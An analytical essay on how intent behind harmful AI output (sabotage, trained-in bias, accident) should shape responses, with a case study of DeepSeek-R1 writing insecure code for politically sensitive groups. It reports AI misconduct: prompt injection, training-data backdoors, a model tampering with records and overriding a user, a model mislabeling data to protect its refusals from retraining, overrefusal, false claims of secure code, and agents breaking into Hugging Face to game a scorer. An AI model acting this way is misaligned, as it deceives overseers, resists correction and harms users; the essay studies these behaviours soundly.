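# When the intent behind an AI system's harmful output should change the response

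## The three kinds of harmful output, and whose intent is meant

An AI system's output can harm people because somebody wanted it to, because the system acquired a harmful tendency in training that nobody wanted, or because the system made an error. Courts, government buyers, security teams and AI researchers all have to decide how far their response should depend on which of these happened. Much of the disagreement is about intent, which means acting in order to bring about a result.

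In a hypothetical case, a furniture retailer asks a coding assistant, an AI system that writes software from plain-language requests, for a web page where customers can look up their orders. The assistant writes the page but leaves out the authentication check, the step that makes visitors log in before they see anything. The page works, and the retailer puts it online. A month later, a stranger goes through the order numbers one by one and copies every customer's name, address and phone number. MITRE's public list of software weaknesses includes this flaw as *CWE-306*, "Missing Authentication for Critical Function".

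The leak could be sabotage, which is harm that a person or the model itself causes on purpose, usually while hiding it. For example, an engineer at the assistant's developer might secretly work for a foreign intelligence service and have trained the assistant to skip the check whenever a request involves customer records.

Or it could come from a trained-in bias, a systematic tendency acquired in training that nobody need have aimed at. The assistant learned from a mass of online tutorials whose authors skip the login step to keep their examples short. It now skips the step for nearly everyone who doesn't ask for it. ("Bias" here covers any such tendency, including ones that have nothing to do with unfairness between groups of people.)

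The flaw in the page may also be accidental, with neither an aim nor a systematic tendency behind it. The assistant almost always writes the check, but this time it rewrote a file late in a long session and lost the four lines containing the check. If asked again, it includes them.

The code and the harm are identical in all three versions, so the retailer's programmer could not learn which version is true by studying the file. The evidence is in what the assistant writes for other customers, in its training data, and in the messages of the people who made it.

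Similar cases without sabotage are easy to find. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of developers working with AI assistants, describes an AI-written page for updating user profiles that took the user's identity from the incoming request, so anyone could edit anyone else's account. Of the 14 participants in the coding sessions, one saw the problem at once, and another found a different one by asking the assistant for further concerns. The other 12 caught no security problem that the task hadn't mentioned. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) sorts the security failures of coding agents into omitted protections, inadequate protections, and vulnerabilities that the agent introduces while repairing something else. The work looks compliant from outside in all three groups, and the last group made up 52 of 170 cases.

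It is harder to say whether such failures are biases or slips, but one experiment gives a hint. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) had two coding tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, each build 100 applications from a plain description, and then again with one added paragraph of security requirements. With the added paragraph, automatic scanners reported about a third fewer problems, and the drop was about the same for both tools. That looks more like a bias in the tools' defaults than a series of slips, though scanner reports are not confirmed vulnerabilities and they cover many problems besides missing logins.

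### Whose intent?

When an AI assistant leaks data, the intent may belong to the developer, a state that controls or has infiltrated the developer, an outside attacker, or the user, meaning the person or company that puts the assistant to work. The model may also have intended the leak, but only in the limited sense of functional intent, which means that its behavior adjusts to bring about a result. The term implies nothing about consciousness. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that the law can work with this limited kind of intent, since courts already infer people's purposes from their conduct and attribute intent to corporations, which have no minds. How far current models have even functional intent is disputed.

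Intents can differ within a single incident. Suppose an attacker plants a line in the online documentation of a popular code library, telling AI assistants to leave out login checks. The retailer's assistant reads the documentation and follows the line. Security researchers call this technique prompt injection. The attacker wants the leak, the retailer wants a working page, and the developer wants a safe product. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) study how to trace a harmful AI agent to whoever deployed it. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, they describe a browsing agent that meets such an instruction on a web page and starts sending data to the attacker. They hold the deployer's account responsible for the session and treat the attacker as the proximate cause.

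The user's intent can also differ from the model's. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which a fictional founder, Marcus, is closing his company and has paid himself $35,000 that he would rather his investors didn't notice. In one run, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, working as an agent on his laptop, removed the payment from the company's records at his request. In another, it first helped him, then found stronger evidence, passed the facts to a lawyer and warned the investors after Marcus had told it to stop. Marcus wanted the same thing both times. Under OpenAI's published rules for its models, both responses were forbidden, and the model should have refused and taken no further action. GPT-5.5 tampered with the records in 13 of 20 runs, but the researchers had searched for this scenario because it brought out bad behavior.

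Someone can also intend an action without intending the harm it causes. According to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), the security firm Red Access found about 5,000 publicly accessible items, built with AI coding tools, that contained sensitive corporate data. Researchers said some of the tools made apps public unless users changed the setting. Base44, one of the toolmakers, replied that the owners of two apps had deliberately made them public. Both accounts may be right. An owner who chooses "public" wants people to see the app, but that doesn't mean they want strangers to read the customer files behind it.

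Classifications that sort harm by intent can put the same event in opposite categories, because they differ on whose intent counts. Chocron and colleagues consider only the deployer's intent, so harm from a model that pursues a mission of its own is "unintentional" as long as its deployer was benign. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, classify harm by which actor has bad intent. Misuse is harm that a user seeks against the developer's wishes. If the AI system knowingly causes harm against those wishes, they call it misalignment and treat the model as an adversary. They classify harm that the system did not know it would cause as a mistake, and harm from the interaction of many parties as a "structural" risk.

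However, a footnote extends their "knowingly" to cases where the model has learned an "instinctive" bias, so the assistant that picked up its habits from tutorials could be classed with the saboteur rather than with the mistakes. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) avoids some of this problem by recording who causes a risk separately from whether it is intentional, which it defines as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. Of the risks it coded from existing frameworks, 35% were intentional, 35% were unintentional, and the rest were unclear. Readers learn little from an incident report that calls a leak unintentional without specifying whose intention is meant.

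### How a model gets its behavior

A coding assistant runs on a language model, a program that uses billions of adjustable numbers to predict what comes next in a text. Nobody sets those numbers by hand, which is why Gervais and Nay compare training to growing something rather than building it. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and code, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to improve the predictions. The model comes to reproduce what is common in that material, so if most sample code lacks a login step, the model's code will tend to lack one too. An attacker who put enough doctored code on the internet could build their own aim into the model at this stage.

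Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as several thousand requests paired with good answers. Because people choose the examples, a saboteur at the developer could add pairs that answer requests about customer records with code that lacks a check. An honest colleague who prefers short, tidy examples might produce much the same model.

In reinforcement learning, a test program, a person or another model scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Suppose the score for the retailer's page depends only on whether the right order appears. A page without a login passes and has one less thing that can fail during the test, so training may favor it even though nobody asked for insecure pages. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are both part of what developers call post-training. Improvements in AI increasingly depend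 on this stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report.

When a model does the grading, its own functional intent can influence the training of the next model. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for which the correct label was "non-compliant". When told that this label would be used to train such refusals away, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of calls. When told that the opposite label would be penalized instead, it did so in 3.3%. In a working pipeline, those false labels would have trained a later model toward behavior that its developer had not chosen.

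A model's behavior also depends on what it reads during use. Companies that deploy a model usually give it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's messages. A line such as "keep the code as short as possible", written to save money, might be enough to make the model leave out the check. Models also usually choose each next piece of text with some randomness, so the same request can produce code with a login one day and without one the next. Many accidental flaws need no further explanation.

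### The ladder of mental states

Knowing where the missing check came from does not settle how badly anyone behaved. US criminal law has more precise terms for this than "deliberate" and "accidental". Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the *Model Penal Code*, a template for state legislatures, defines four mental states, ranked from most to least culpable. Pennsylvania is one state that enacted all four, in its General Assembly's *General requirements of culpability*. It calls the most culpable one "intentionally", where the Code uses "purposely". The Code treats the two words as equivalent, so intent in its strict sense covers only the most culpable mental state.

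| Mental state | What the Code requires as to a harmful result | The assistant's developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | Trains the assistant to drop the check in order to get at customer data |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | Wants only the sales, but is sure that customers' data will leak |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross departure from law-abiding conduct | Sees in its own tests that the check is often missing, and releases on schedule without a warning |
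| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk and is not, in a gross departure from reasonable care | Never tests for missing checks |

The reckless developer doesn't fit naturally into the categories of sabotage, trained-in bias or accidental flaw. It is not a saboteur, because it would be glad if nothing ever leaked. The check may be missing because of a bias or a slip, but calling it either one leaves out the fact that an executive read the test results and went ahead. The categories describe where a flaw came from, while the ladder describes what a person was aware of when making a particular decision. The same bias can be present whether a developer knew about it, disregarded the risk or never looked.

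The ladder also applies separately to each element of an offense. A retailer who tells the assistant to "skip the login for now" is purposeful about the missing check and perhaps only reckless about the leak.

Gervais and Nay see recklessness as one promising route for criminal law here, because it shifts attention from the moment of harm to the decision to deploy. They argue that as evidence about how AI agents behave accumulates, companies will find it harder to plead ignorance, and a company that declines to run available tests may look willfully blind. The Code requires a risk that is both substantial and unjustifiable, so a developer's knowledge that its models sometimes err does not by itself make a release reckless. Gervais and Nay do not claim that every deployment is reckless either.

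### What people use intent for

One reason to ask about intent is to assign blame. The engineer who planted the flaw and the tutorial writers who never thought about the retailer deserve different responses, and most people would think so even if the two leaks did equal damage.

Intent also helps predict behavior. Someone who wants harm will work around obstacles that an honest party won't. Chocron and colleagues build their tracing method on this difference. To trace a benign deployer's agent, investigators can plant an odd reference code where the agent will read it, then ask the model's vendor to search its logs for that code. A malicious deployer may strip out anything that looks like a marker, so investigators instead hide the signal in features of the text that the agent needs for its task. Similarly, the law attaches heavier duties to intentional conduct, partly because, according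 to Gervais and Nay, such conduct signals a different kind of risk.

The remaining use is choosing a repair. Shah and colleagues group risks by who has bad intent because defenses against hostile people differ from defenses against a hostile AI system, while ordinary testing does much to prevent mistakes. Lynch and colleagues similarly argue that a model that doesn't recognize the harm needs different safeguards from one that recognizes it and proceeds anyway.

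The answers may differ. The attacker is to blame for the doctored documentation, but the attacker's state of mind is a poor guide to what happens next. Any assistant that reads the page and obeys it will drop the check, whatever its developer or user wants, and people who did nothing malicious have to make the repair. There may be nobody much to blame for the bias learned from tutorials, but that failure is more predictable than the saboteur's, which might appear only in response to a particular kind of request. Repair can also come before diagnosis, as when Andročec's extra paragraph removed a third of the reported problems without anyone establishing why the tools had left them in. The same paragraph might do nothing against a planted flaw, because whoever planted the flaw could have trained the assistant to ignore that kind of request.

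## A hard case: insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

In November 2025 CrowdStrike, a US security software company, reported a real counterpart to the retailer's missing login check. It had tested DeepSeek-R1, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 wrote insecure code more often when the request mentioned people or places that the Chinese Communist Party considers politically sensitive, even though these had nothing to do with the programming. Sabotage, a trained-in bias or a run of accidental flaws could each produce this result, and the published tests do not show which one did.

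### The November test

R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested the full version, which has 671 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Using the raw model ruled out interference from any filters DeepSeek's app may add.

The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten security categories, such as databases and cryptography. Each system prompt began by describing the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. The researchers then added a phrase about the customer, a phrase about geography or politics, both, or neither. One version ended "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The geographic and political phrases covered the USA, Taiwan, Tibet, Hong Kong, the South China Sea disputes, the Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim people in China's Xinjiang region),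 Falun Gong (a spiritual movement that China bans) and the Islamic State. The researchers ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

Another language model graded the answers from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person graded 85 randomly chosen answers on the same scale, and the grading model was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code when compared with the person's grades.

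With no added phrase, 19% of R1's answers were vulnerable. That is not much higher than the 16% that Bushell-Embling (2025), in *CrowdStrike says it found a killswitch in DeepSeek*, gives for a Western reasoning model with 120 billion parameters. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but it is closer to 43%, or about eight more vulnerable answers per hundred. The researchers also report significant increases for mentions of Falun Gong and Uyghurs, but don't give the rates.

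One task was to write a program that receives payment notices from PayPal. R1 wrote it securely, but when the prompt mentioned a financial institution in Tibet, R1 put secret values directly into the code and handled incoming data unsafely. The code was not valid PHP, the web programming language it was written in, yet R1 assured the user that it followed PayPal's best practices.

In a follow-up, the researchers combined several triggers in a longer request for a website where local Uyghurs could network and arrange to meet. R1 built a working site with a sign-up form and an administrators' panel but no authentication, so any visitor could open the panel and read the members' data. The team repeated the request several times and found severe vulnerabilities every time. In 35% of the versions, R1 protected passwords badly or not at all. A request for a football fan club's site produced much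 milder flaws. This result is the most alarming but also the least well measured, because CrowdStrike did not publish the number of runs or scores for the two sites.

R1 also refused 45% of coding requests made for Falun Gong, which Western models almost always accepted. In the reasoning it writes before answering, R1 sometimes described the group as sensitive, planned to focus on the technical side and outlined the program in detail, but then gave a one-line refusal. No outside filter was running, so this behavior must come from the model itself. The researchers called it an "intrinsic kill switch".

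The refusals are good evidence that political training affects how R1 handles ordinary coding requests, but they don't show that anyone planted vulnerabilities. *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, conflates CrowdStrike's findings on refusals and vulnerabilities. It states that the vulnerabilities appeared only after R1 had finished reasoning, but CrowdStrike had reported that pattern only for the refusals.

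### The September test

In September, the Washington Post had reported on an earlier CrowdStrike test, whose numbers are easy to confuse with November's. According to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, requests for industrial control software were the riskiest type, with flaws in 22.8% of answers, rising to 42.1% when the request named the Islamic State as the operator. Code for Tibet, Taiwan and Falun Gong was "somewhat" more likely to be poor. DeepSeek refused 61% of the Islamic State requests and 45% of those for Falun Gong. Code for American customers was the safest, according to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*.

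The largest effect in either test therefore concerns the Islamic State, which Western models won't help at all. The Chinese government is not alone in disapproving of the group.

The September figures also make November's headline number harder to interpret. The prompt about a control system in Tibet changed both the type of system and the place. If control systems without a named place also had a 22.8% rate in November, the mention of Tibet would account for only 4.4 of the 8.2 extra percentage points. CrowdStrike has not published that rate, so outsiders can't check. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected the company of picking out its worst results, because it gave a figure for this specific scenario but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general.

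### Four explanations

In September, Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, and other experts gave the Post several explanations. One was that DeepSeek might be sabotaging some users' code under government directives. Another was that the training data might include less code, or worse code, from regions such as Tibet.

The November researchers favored the explanation that the insecure code was a side effect of political training. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have trained R1 to comply. R1 could then have learned to associate certain names with bad things, and this could have affected its code. The researchers compared this to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example leads to broad misbehavior. The remaining possibility is that there is little or no effect and chance or the automatic grader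 produced the differences.

| Explanation | Groups affected | Kind of flaw | Related models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordered sabotage | Those Beijing wants to harm | Working code with openings an attacker can use | Other DeepSeek models, and other Chinese developers' models if the state gave the order |
| Side effect of political training | Any group the model has learned to see as bad | A mixture, including code that simply fails | Models with similar training, or trained on R1's answers |
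| Thinner training data | Any place with little good code online, whatever its politics | Ordinary beginners' errors | Models from any country that learned from similar data |
| Chance or grading error | A list that changes when someone repeats the test | Flaws that a different grader doesn't confirm | No stable pattern |

The choice of groups affected is some evidence against thin data as the explanation. Taiwan has a large technology industry, and Falun Gong is not a region. A proper test would include places that have little published code and no dispute with the Chinese government, such as Laos or Malawi, but CrowdStrike's list has none. It also has no notorious group unconnected to China, such as a Mexican drug cartel. If the model wrote worse code for a cartel too, that would be consistent with it reacting to anything it has learned to treat as bad, and would be surprising if the Chinese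 government had ordered the flaws.

The flaws look crude for sabotage. Invalid PHP fails before anyone can exploit it. A spy could use the open administrators' panel, but any stranger could find it, including a reviewer. A careful saboteur would prefer a subtle weakness that only the saboteur knew to look for, repeated across many programs. CrowdStrike graded how severe the flaws were but published no analysis of whether they formed such a pattern.

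The researchers tested one related model, a smaller "distilled" version of R1 that DeepSeek made by training an existing 70-billion-parameter Llama model on R1's answers. It showed largely the same biases, often in a more extreme form. Llama comes from Meta, so gaps in DeepSeek's pretraining data are an unlikely cause of the distilled model's biases. But training on R1's answers could have passed on either a planted tendency or an accidental one, so the result doesn't show whether the biases were sabotage or a side effect. CrowdStrike published no results for other Chinese developers' models, and no figures for how the same phrases changed Western models' code.

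Independent evidence suggests that R1 has had political training. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1's answers to 100 questions on China-sensitive topics differed markedly from those of a mostly Western comparison group, while its answers to 100 questions on US politics did not. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) screened 46 models and found that refusals specific to China-sensitive topics were concentrated among Chinese models. Neither study looked at code, so the link from political training to insecure programs is still a conjecture.

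Researchers could test this conjecture fairly easily. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), independent groups have retrained or edited R1 so that it answers political questions while keeping most of its abilities. Running CrowdStrike's 50 tasks on such a version would show whether the security gap shrinks along with the censorship. Researchers could also use the method in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), which identifies a feature inside R1 associated with Chinese government positions and adjusts its strength. If weakening that feature made code for Tibet safer, the result would strongly support the political explanation. It would not entirely rule out sabotage, because a planted tendency might depend on the same feature.

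The language of the prompts may also matter. CrowdStrike wrote its prompts in English, and *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* found that six of eight models which answered political questions factually in English refused or slanted their answers in Chinese. If political training caused the insecure code, the gap should probably be wider in Chinese.

### Chance, grading and a failed replication

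Each combination of phrases produced 250 answers, so 27.2% means 68 vulnerable programs, against about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, luck alone would produce a gap that large in about 3% of comparisons, so we would expect three or four such gaps among the 120 combinations. CrowdStrike does not name its statistical test or say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons.

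A much larger study shows that raw differences can mislead. In *Identity or Prompt Noise?*, Eren, Barron and colleagues (2026) had seven models write 30.7 million programs while assigning them an irrelevant gender, country or occupation. Country seemed to matter most in 12 of 14 comparisons. The team then shuffled the labels 1,000 times to see how much variation chance would produce, and the typical country effect disappeared. They tested no DeepSeek model and did not measure security, but CrowdStrike could apply the same shuffle to the answers it already has.

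Irrelevant details can also lower code quality when they have no political meaning. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with descriptions of 18 different users. The model solved fewer problems with every description than with none, by 1.54 percentage points on average. Only one of the differences was significant after correction, and security flaws followed no systematic pattern. Even so, a fair test of "based in Tibet" would compare it with another place name, and CrowdStrike's published baseline contains no place name.

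The automatic grader is another weak point, because it may have been harsher on code that mentioned Uyghurs or Tibet. A person checked only 85 answers, less than one per combination, which is far too few to tell. The 9% error rate is harmless if the errors fall evenly, but it is about as large as the difference under study. Human graders could settle this by scoring a few hundred programs with the names removed.

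One independent attempt to repeat the finding failed. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* describes work by gersonkroiz and Aditya Singh in MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. They tried two of the prominent triggers and a control on 20 tasks, five times each, and saw no noticeable difference. They got the same result with simpler yes-or-no grading and with 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a test set from Meta and CrowdStrike that grades code with fixed software rules instead of a language model. In separate tests of general coding ability, R1 seemed to work normally but began to refuse when the prompt described a company as affiliated with a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

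This weakens CrowdStrike's result but doesn't overturn it. With 100 answers per condition, an experiment would miss a rise from 19% to 27% about seven times in ten. In the version closest to CrowdStrike's, 85% of R1's answers counted as vulnerable even without a trigger, which left little room for an increase. The gap between that 85% and CrowdStrike's 19% suggests that the tasks or the grading differed greatly. gersonkroiz acknowledged having no security background and pointed out that CrowdStrike had left out details that a replication might need.

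DeepSeek has not helped to clear up the matter. It had not answered the Post when Tom's Hardware reported the September test, and Fu (2025), in *DeepSeek Has ‘Kill Switch’ to Shut Down Topics That Beijing Wants Censored*, received no response in December. (Fu's publisher belongs to the Epoch Media Group, which has close ties to Falun Gong.)

### "Not bias" but a supply-chain risk?

CrowdStrike's researchers wrote that they lacked the information to determine the cause, but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained its models specifically to produce insecure code. Meyers was much less guarded in a statement quoted by Underhill (2025) in *CrowdStrike Finds Bias Triggers That Weaken DeepSeek-R1 Code Safety*. He said that if a model's performance changes with geopolitics, "that's not bias, that's a supply-chain risk", and he called such a system a "Loyal Language Model".

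Meyers has a point if he only means that a customer can unknowingly inherit a danger from a supplier, whatever its cause. But "loyal" suggests that the model serves someone's purpose. The researchers had declined to claim that, and they called the effect a bias throughout. In US procurement law, a supply-chain risk involves an adversary who sabotages or subverts a system, so an unintended side effect of training doesn't qualify.

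CrowdStrike profits when companies worry about the security of their AI tools, and its post ends by inviting readers to try its products. That is a good reason to ask for the full data, but not to dismiss the study, especially since the researchers chose the less sensational explanation. Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman who sponsored a bill to ban DeepSeek from US government devices, was less careful. Uren reports that he cited the research as proof that the Chinese Communist Party would use any tool to undermine national security.

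### What users can do in the meantime

Nearly one in five of R1's answers was vulnerable even without a trigger, which is too high a rate for anyone to publish its code unread. The Western reasoning model was only slightly better. Someone other than the model that wrote the code should check how it handles logins, passwords and secret values before release, and automatic scanners can catch some other flaws. Underhill also recommends keeping AI-written code out of important repositories until it has passed review.

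Companies can leave their name, location and politics out of the system prompt when the task doesn't need them. They can also run a small version of the experiment, giving the model their own typical tasks many times with and without those details and having a reviewer grade the code without knowing which is which. They should test the exact copy they use, because *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* found political divergence in the public release of R1 but not in the version hosted by Amazon's cloud service. Just Security notes that nobody can recall a model's weights after people have downloaded them, so a repair by DeepSeek might never reach copies already in use.

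A Uyghur community center can't easily hide who its website is for. It has good reason to use another model now, because switching takes little effort and a leaked membership list could put people in danger. Someone would still need to check that the new site requires visitors to log in.

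## Arguments for responding to intent and for responding to harm

A Uyghur community center can stop using DeepSeek-R1 without knowing why the model writes insecure code. Deciding whether to trust DeepSeek's next model is harder, because that depends on what the company and its models are likely to do. Many people would judge this by intent. If someone ordered the flaws, they will probably order more, but if the flaws were a side effect of training, DeepSeek may be glad to remove them.

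### The predictive argument

Spelled out, this reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. What someone intends usually reflects a lasting disposition, meaning a tendency to act in a certain way when the occasion arises.
2. Dispositions cause later acts.
3. How much harm an act does depends partly on luck.
4. Intent is therefore a better guide than observed harm to what that person will do next.

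Intent can help predict what someone will do next, which the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon calls its "predictive significance." In *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon (2008) otherwise gives intent only a limited role in deciding whether an act is permissible. *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* (Lillehammer, 2010) explains that he separates whether an act is permissible from how well the person decided what to do. Breaking a promise is normally wrong because of the promise, and a selfish reason for breaking it is a further criticism of the person. But if someone breaks a promise to hurt a friend, the friend has good reason to worry about what that person will do next.

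In his part of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, Scanlon imagines a military commander who asks the prime minister to approve a raid on a munitions factory. The raid will kill some nearby civilians. It would be strange for the prime minister to reply that it depends on whether the commander would be aiming at the civilians, because the expected deaths and the military benefit are the same either way. The commander's aim matters if it changes what happens afterward. If the first bomb misses the civilians, a crew that wants to kill them may come back to try again, while a crew that wants to destroy the factory won't.

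The same distinction applies to the retailer's order page. A page that shows customers' addresses to strangers is unacceptable no matter who wanted it that way. The saboteur's intent matters because he may notice the repair and plant something else.

### Harm and luck

The premise about luck is the least controversial. Philosophers discuss it as moral luck, which occurs when we can correctly judge people for something that depends largely on factors beyond their control (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Moral Luck*, 2004). For example, two would-be murderers make the same plan and carry it out in the same way, each firing at head height, but one of the victims trips at that moment and the bullet misses. Most people blame the successful killer more. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why the law should punish a criminal less because the harm happened not to occur, when he may be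 "equally dangerous and equally wicked".

Luck also affects which careless people cause harm. Two drivers may both forget to have their brakes checked, but only one finds a child in the road. If two retailers put the same unprotected page online and a stranger discovers only one of them, someone who responded only to harm would leave the other page up.

Adam Smith concluded that all praise and blame must ultimately belong to intentions. But luck affects intentions too. The philosopher Thomas Nagel gave the example of people who collaborated with the Nazis in 1930s Germany but might have led exemplary lives if their employers had moved them to Argentina in 1929. This is a problem for anyone who wants to blame people only for what they control. It also makes prediction harder. A disposition may show itself only in certain circumstances, so someone who has seen a person's intentions in one setting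 can easily misjudge what that person would do in another.

### Experiments with people

In experiments, people rely on intent when they choose whom to deal with, but pay more attention to harm when they punish. Martin and Cushman (2015), in *To Punish or to Leave*, had 117 students play a dice game. One player in each pair, the roller, divided $4 by choosing and rolling one of two dice. The selfish die had a two-thirds chance of giving the roller everything and a one-third chance of an even split. The fair die had the opposite odds, so a roller could mean well and still leave the other player with nothing.

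Thirty-one of the other players could then raise or lower the roller's money by up to $2. Of these, 14 took the choice of die into account and 14 the result. Another 31 could instead keep the same roller for a second round or switch to a new one. Of these, 24 responded to the choice of die and eight to the result.

Martin and Cushman explain the difference by what each response is for. Punishment serves to teach, and even a well-meaning person can learn from it to take more care. Someone deciding whether to leave a partner only has to judge how the partner would behave if the two stayed together. Martin and Cushman admit that the teaching explanation fits this game badly, because a roller who chose the fair die had nothing to learn. They suggest that people punish accidents out of a general habit that is useful elsewhere.

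The groups were small, and the statistics depend on whether the analysis includes the 12 people in the punishment group who responded to neither the die nor the result. Most of them gave away the full $2 every time. Without them, the two groups differ clearly in their response to results but not in their response to intent, and including them reverses this pattern. Both differences became significant only when the researchers added hypothetical answers from the rollers. *Cost and Normativity in Punishment and Partner Rejection* (Szanton, Martin and colleagues, 2024) still describes the pattern in the same terms, but cites the 2015 experiment for it.

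Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, analyzed how 338 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player can pay to give the other a benefit larger than the payment. In the main versions, each move had a one-in-eight chance of turning into its opposite, so a player who meant to cooperate sometimes failed to. Some players saw only the resulting moves, while others also saw what their partner had meant to do.

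| Benefit of cooperating, relative to its cost | Cooperation when intentions were hidden | Cooperation when intentions were visible | Cooperation when moves never misfired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 times | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| 4 times | 59% | 75% | 78% |

When a partner's intended move differed from the actual one, players' next moves matched the intended one 82% of the time. A minority of players also took the actual move into account. About 15% punished accidental defections when cooperation paid little, and about 19% forgave partners who had tried to defect and failed when it paid a lot.

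These experiments are good evidence of how people use intent, but they don't test whether intent predicts behavior better than harm does. Martin and Cushman presume that it does. In the repeated game, ignoring accidents has a separate advantage, because it keeps a single accident from ruining a good partnership.

"Intent" is also unusually simple in both games. It is the die a player picked or the move a player chose, so nobody has to guess at a motive. A player who leaves a roller for picking the selfish die is responding to a known two-thirds risk of getting nothing. That is closer to judging a developer for releasing an untested model than to judging the developer's hidden motives.

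### Do the premises hold for AI?

The premise that intent reflects a lasting disposition looks doubtful for AI models, because a new prompt or an update can quickly change their behavior. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reviews 18 incidents from 2026 in which AI agents broke rules. In one group, Claude models attacked real computer systems during security exercises. Signs that an attack was unauthorized made Claude Opus 4.7 significantly less likely to go ahead. When Anthropic reran the incidents, newer models acted harmfully in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Claude Mythos 5.

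But a prompt doesn't change the model itself, which is more fixed between updates than any person. The premise holds if we describe the disposition together with its conditions, for example "leaves out the login check when the request mentions customer records". It fails if we call a model malicious or benign and expect that label to be accurate under every prompt.

The predictive argument works best for the intent of the people behind a model. An engineer who doctored the training data while secretly working for an intelligence service can doctor the next training set too when the developer retrains the model. Knowing the engineer's intent helps the developer predict this further sabotage, which no test of the current model could reveal.

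If dispositions cause later acts, a harmful disposition is more serious in an AI model than in a person. A dishonest clerk works in one office, but copies of a model with the same disposition can harm thousands of customers at once.

Because a model can be copied, investigators can also test its dispositions without relying on its intent. We guess at people's dispositions from their intentions partly because we can't put them in exactly the same situation again. The retailer can ask the model for the order page a thousand times and count how many versions lack a login.

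Martin and Cushman's dice illustrate how much more an observer can learn from many outcomes than from one. Suppose the observer sees only the results and initially thinks either die is equally likely to be in use. Each selfish result doubles the odds that it is the selfish die, and each fair result halves them. One selfish result therefore gives odds of only 2 to 1, so a single outcome is a poor guide. But 20 selfish results and ten fair ones give odds of 2 to the power of 10, or about 1,000 to 1. The predictive argument compares intent with one harmful outcome, but luck matters much less when there are many.

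However, counting could miss the flaw if the saboteur had made it appear only when a request names a particular bank, because a thousand ordinary requests would all produce safe pages. Investigators who knew the saboteur's intent would know which names to try, but they would still have to run the test.

Investigators also have to find out what the intent was, which Rand and colleagues' players did not have to do. In a follow-up, *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) let players say what they had meant to do, and players were free to lie. Most messages were honest, but most players lied at least occasionally. The messages increased cooperation when it paid well and reduced it when it paid little. Models' stated reasons can also mislead, so an investigator who relies on them faces a similar problem.

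When players in the original experiment couldn't see intentions, many waited for two or three defections before retaliating. Rand and colleagues think these players were trying to infer what their partners intended. Waiting for more evidence is also sensible when it is unclear why a model produced a harmful output, as long as nobody gets badly hurt in the meantime.

### Judging means instead of motives

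Lemieux and Abouzeid, both at Georgetown University, argue that people can prevent harm from AI agents without determining why the agents acted. They borrow the idea from routine activity theory in criminology, which holds that crime occurs when a likely offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is present. The theory takes the supply of offenders as given and doesn't try to explain their motives. Later versions added "handlers", who restrain the offender, and "place managers", who control the setting.

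The approach is easy to apply to the retailer's page. The developer is a handler and can train the assistant to include the check. The hosting company manages the place and can block pages that let anyone see customer records. A programmer who reviews the code is a guardian. Lemieux and Abouzeid assign the duty to prevent harm according to these roles and keep it separate from blame and legal liability.

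Their most striking example is an attack in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents running on an OpenAI research model broke into the company's systems during a test of hacking skills. Nobody disputes which agents did it, but accounts differ on why. Hugging Face's investigators thought an agent was trying to steal the answers to the test. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that agents most often joined in because they were curious about the scoring program and hoped to trick it. OpenAI reported that most of the agents already had the right answer but believed the scoring program also required a particular method.

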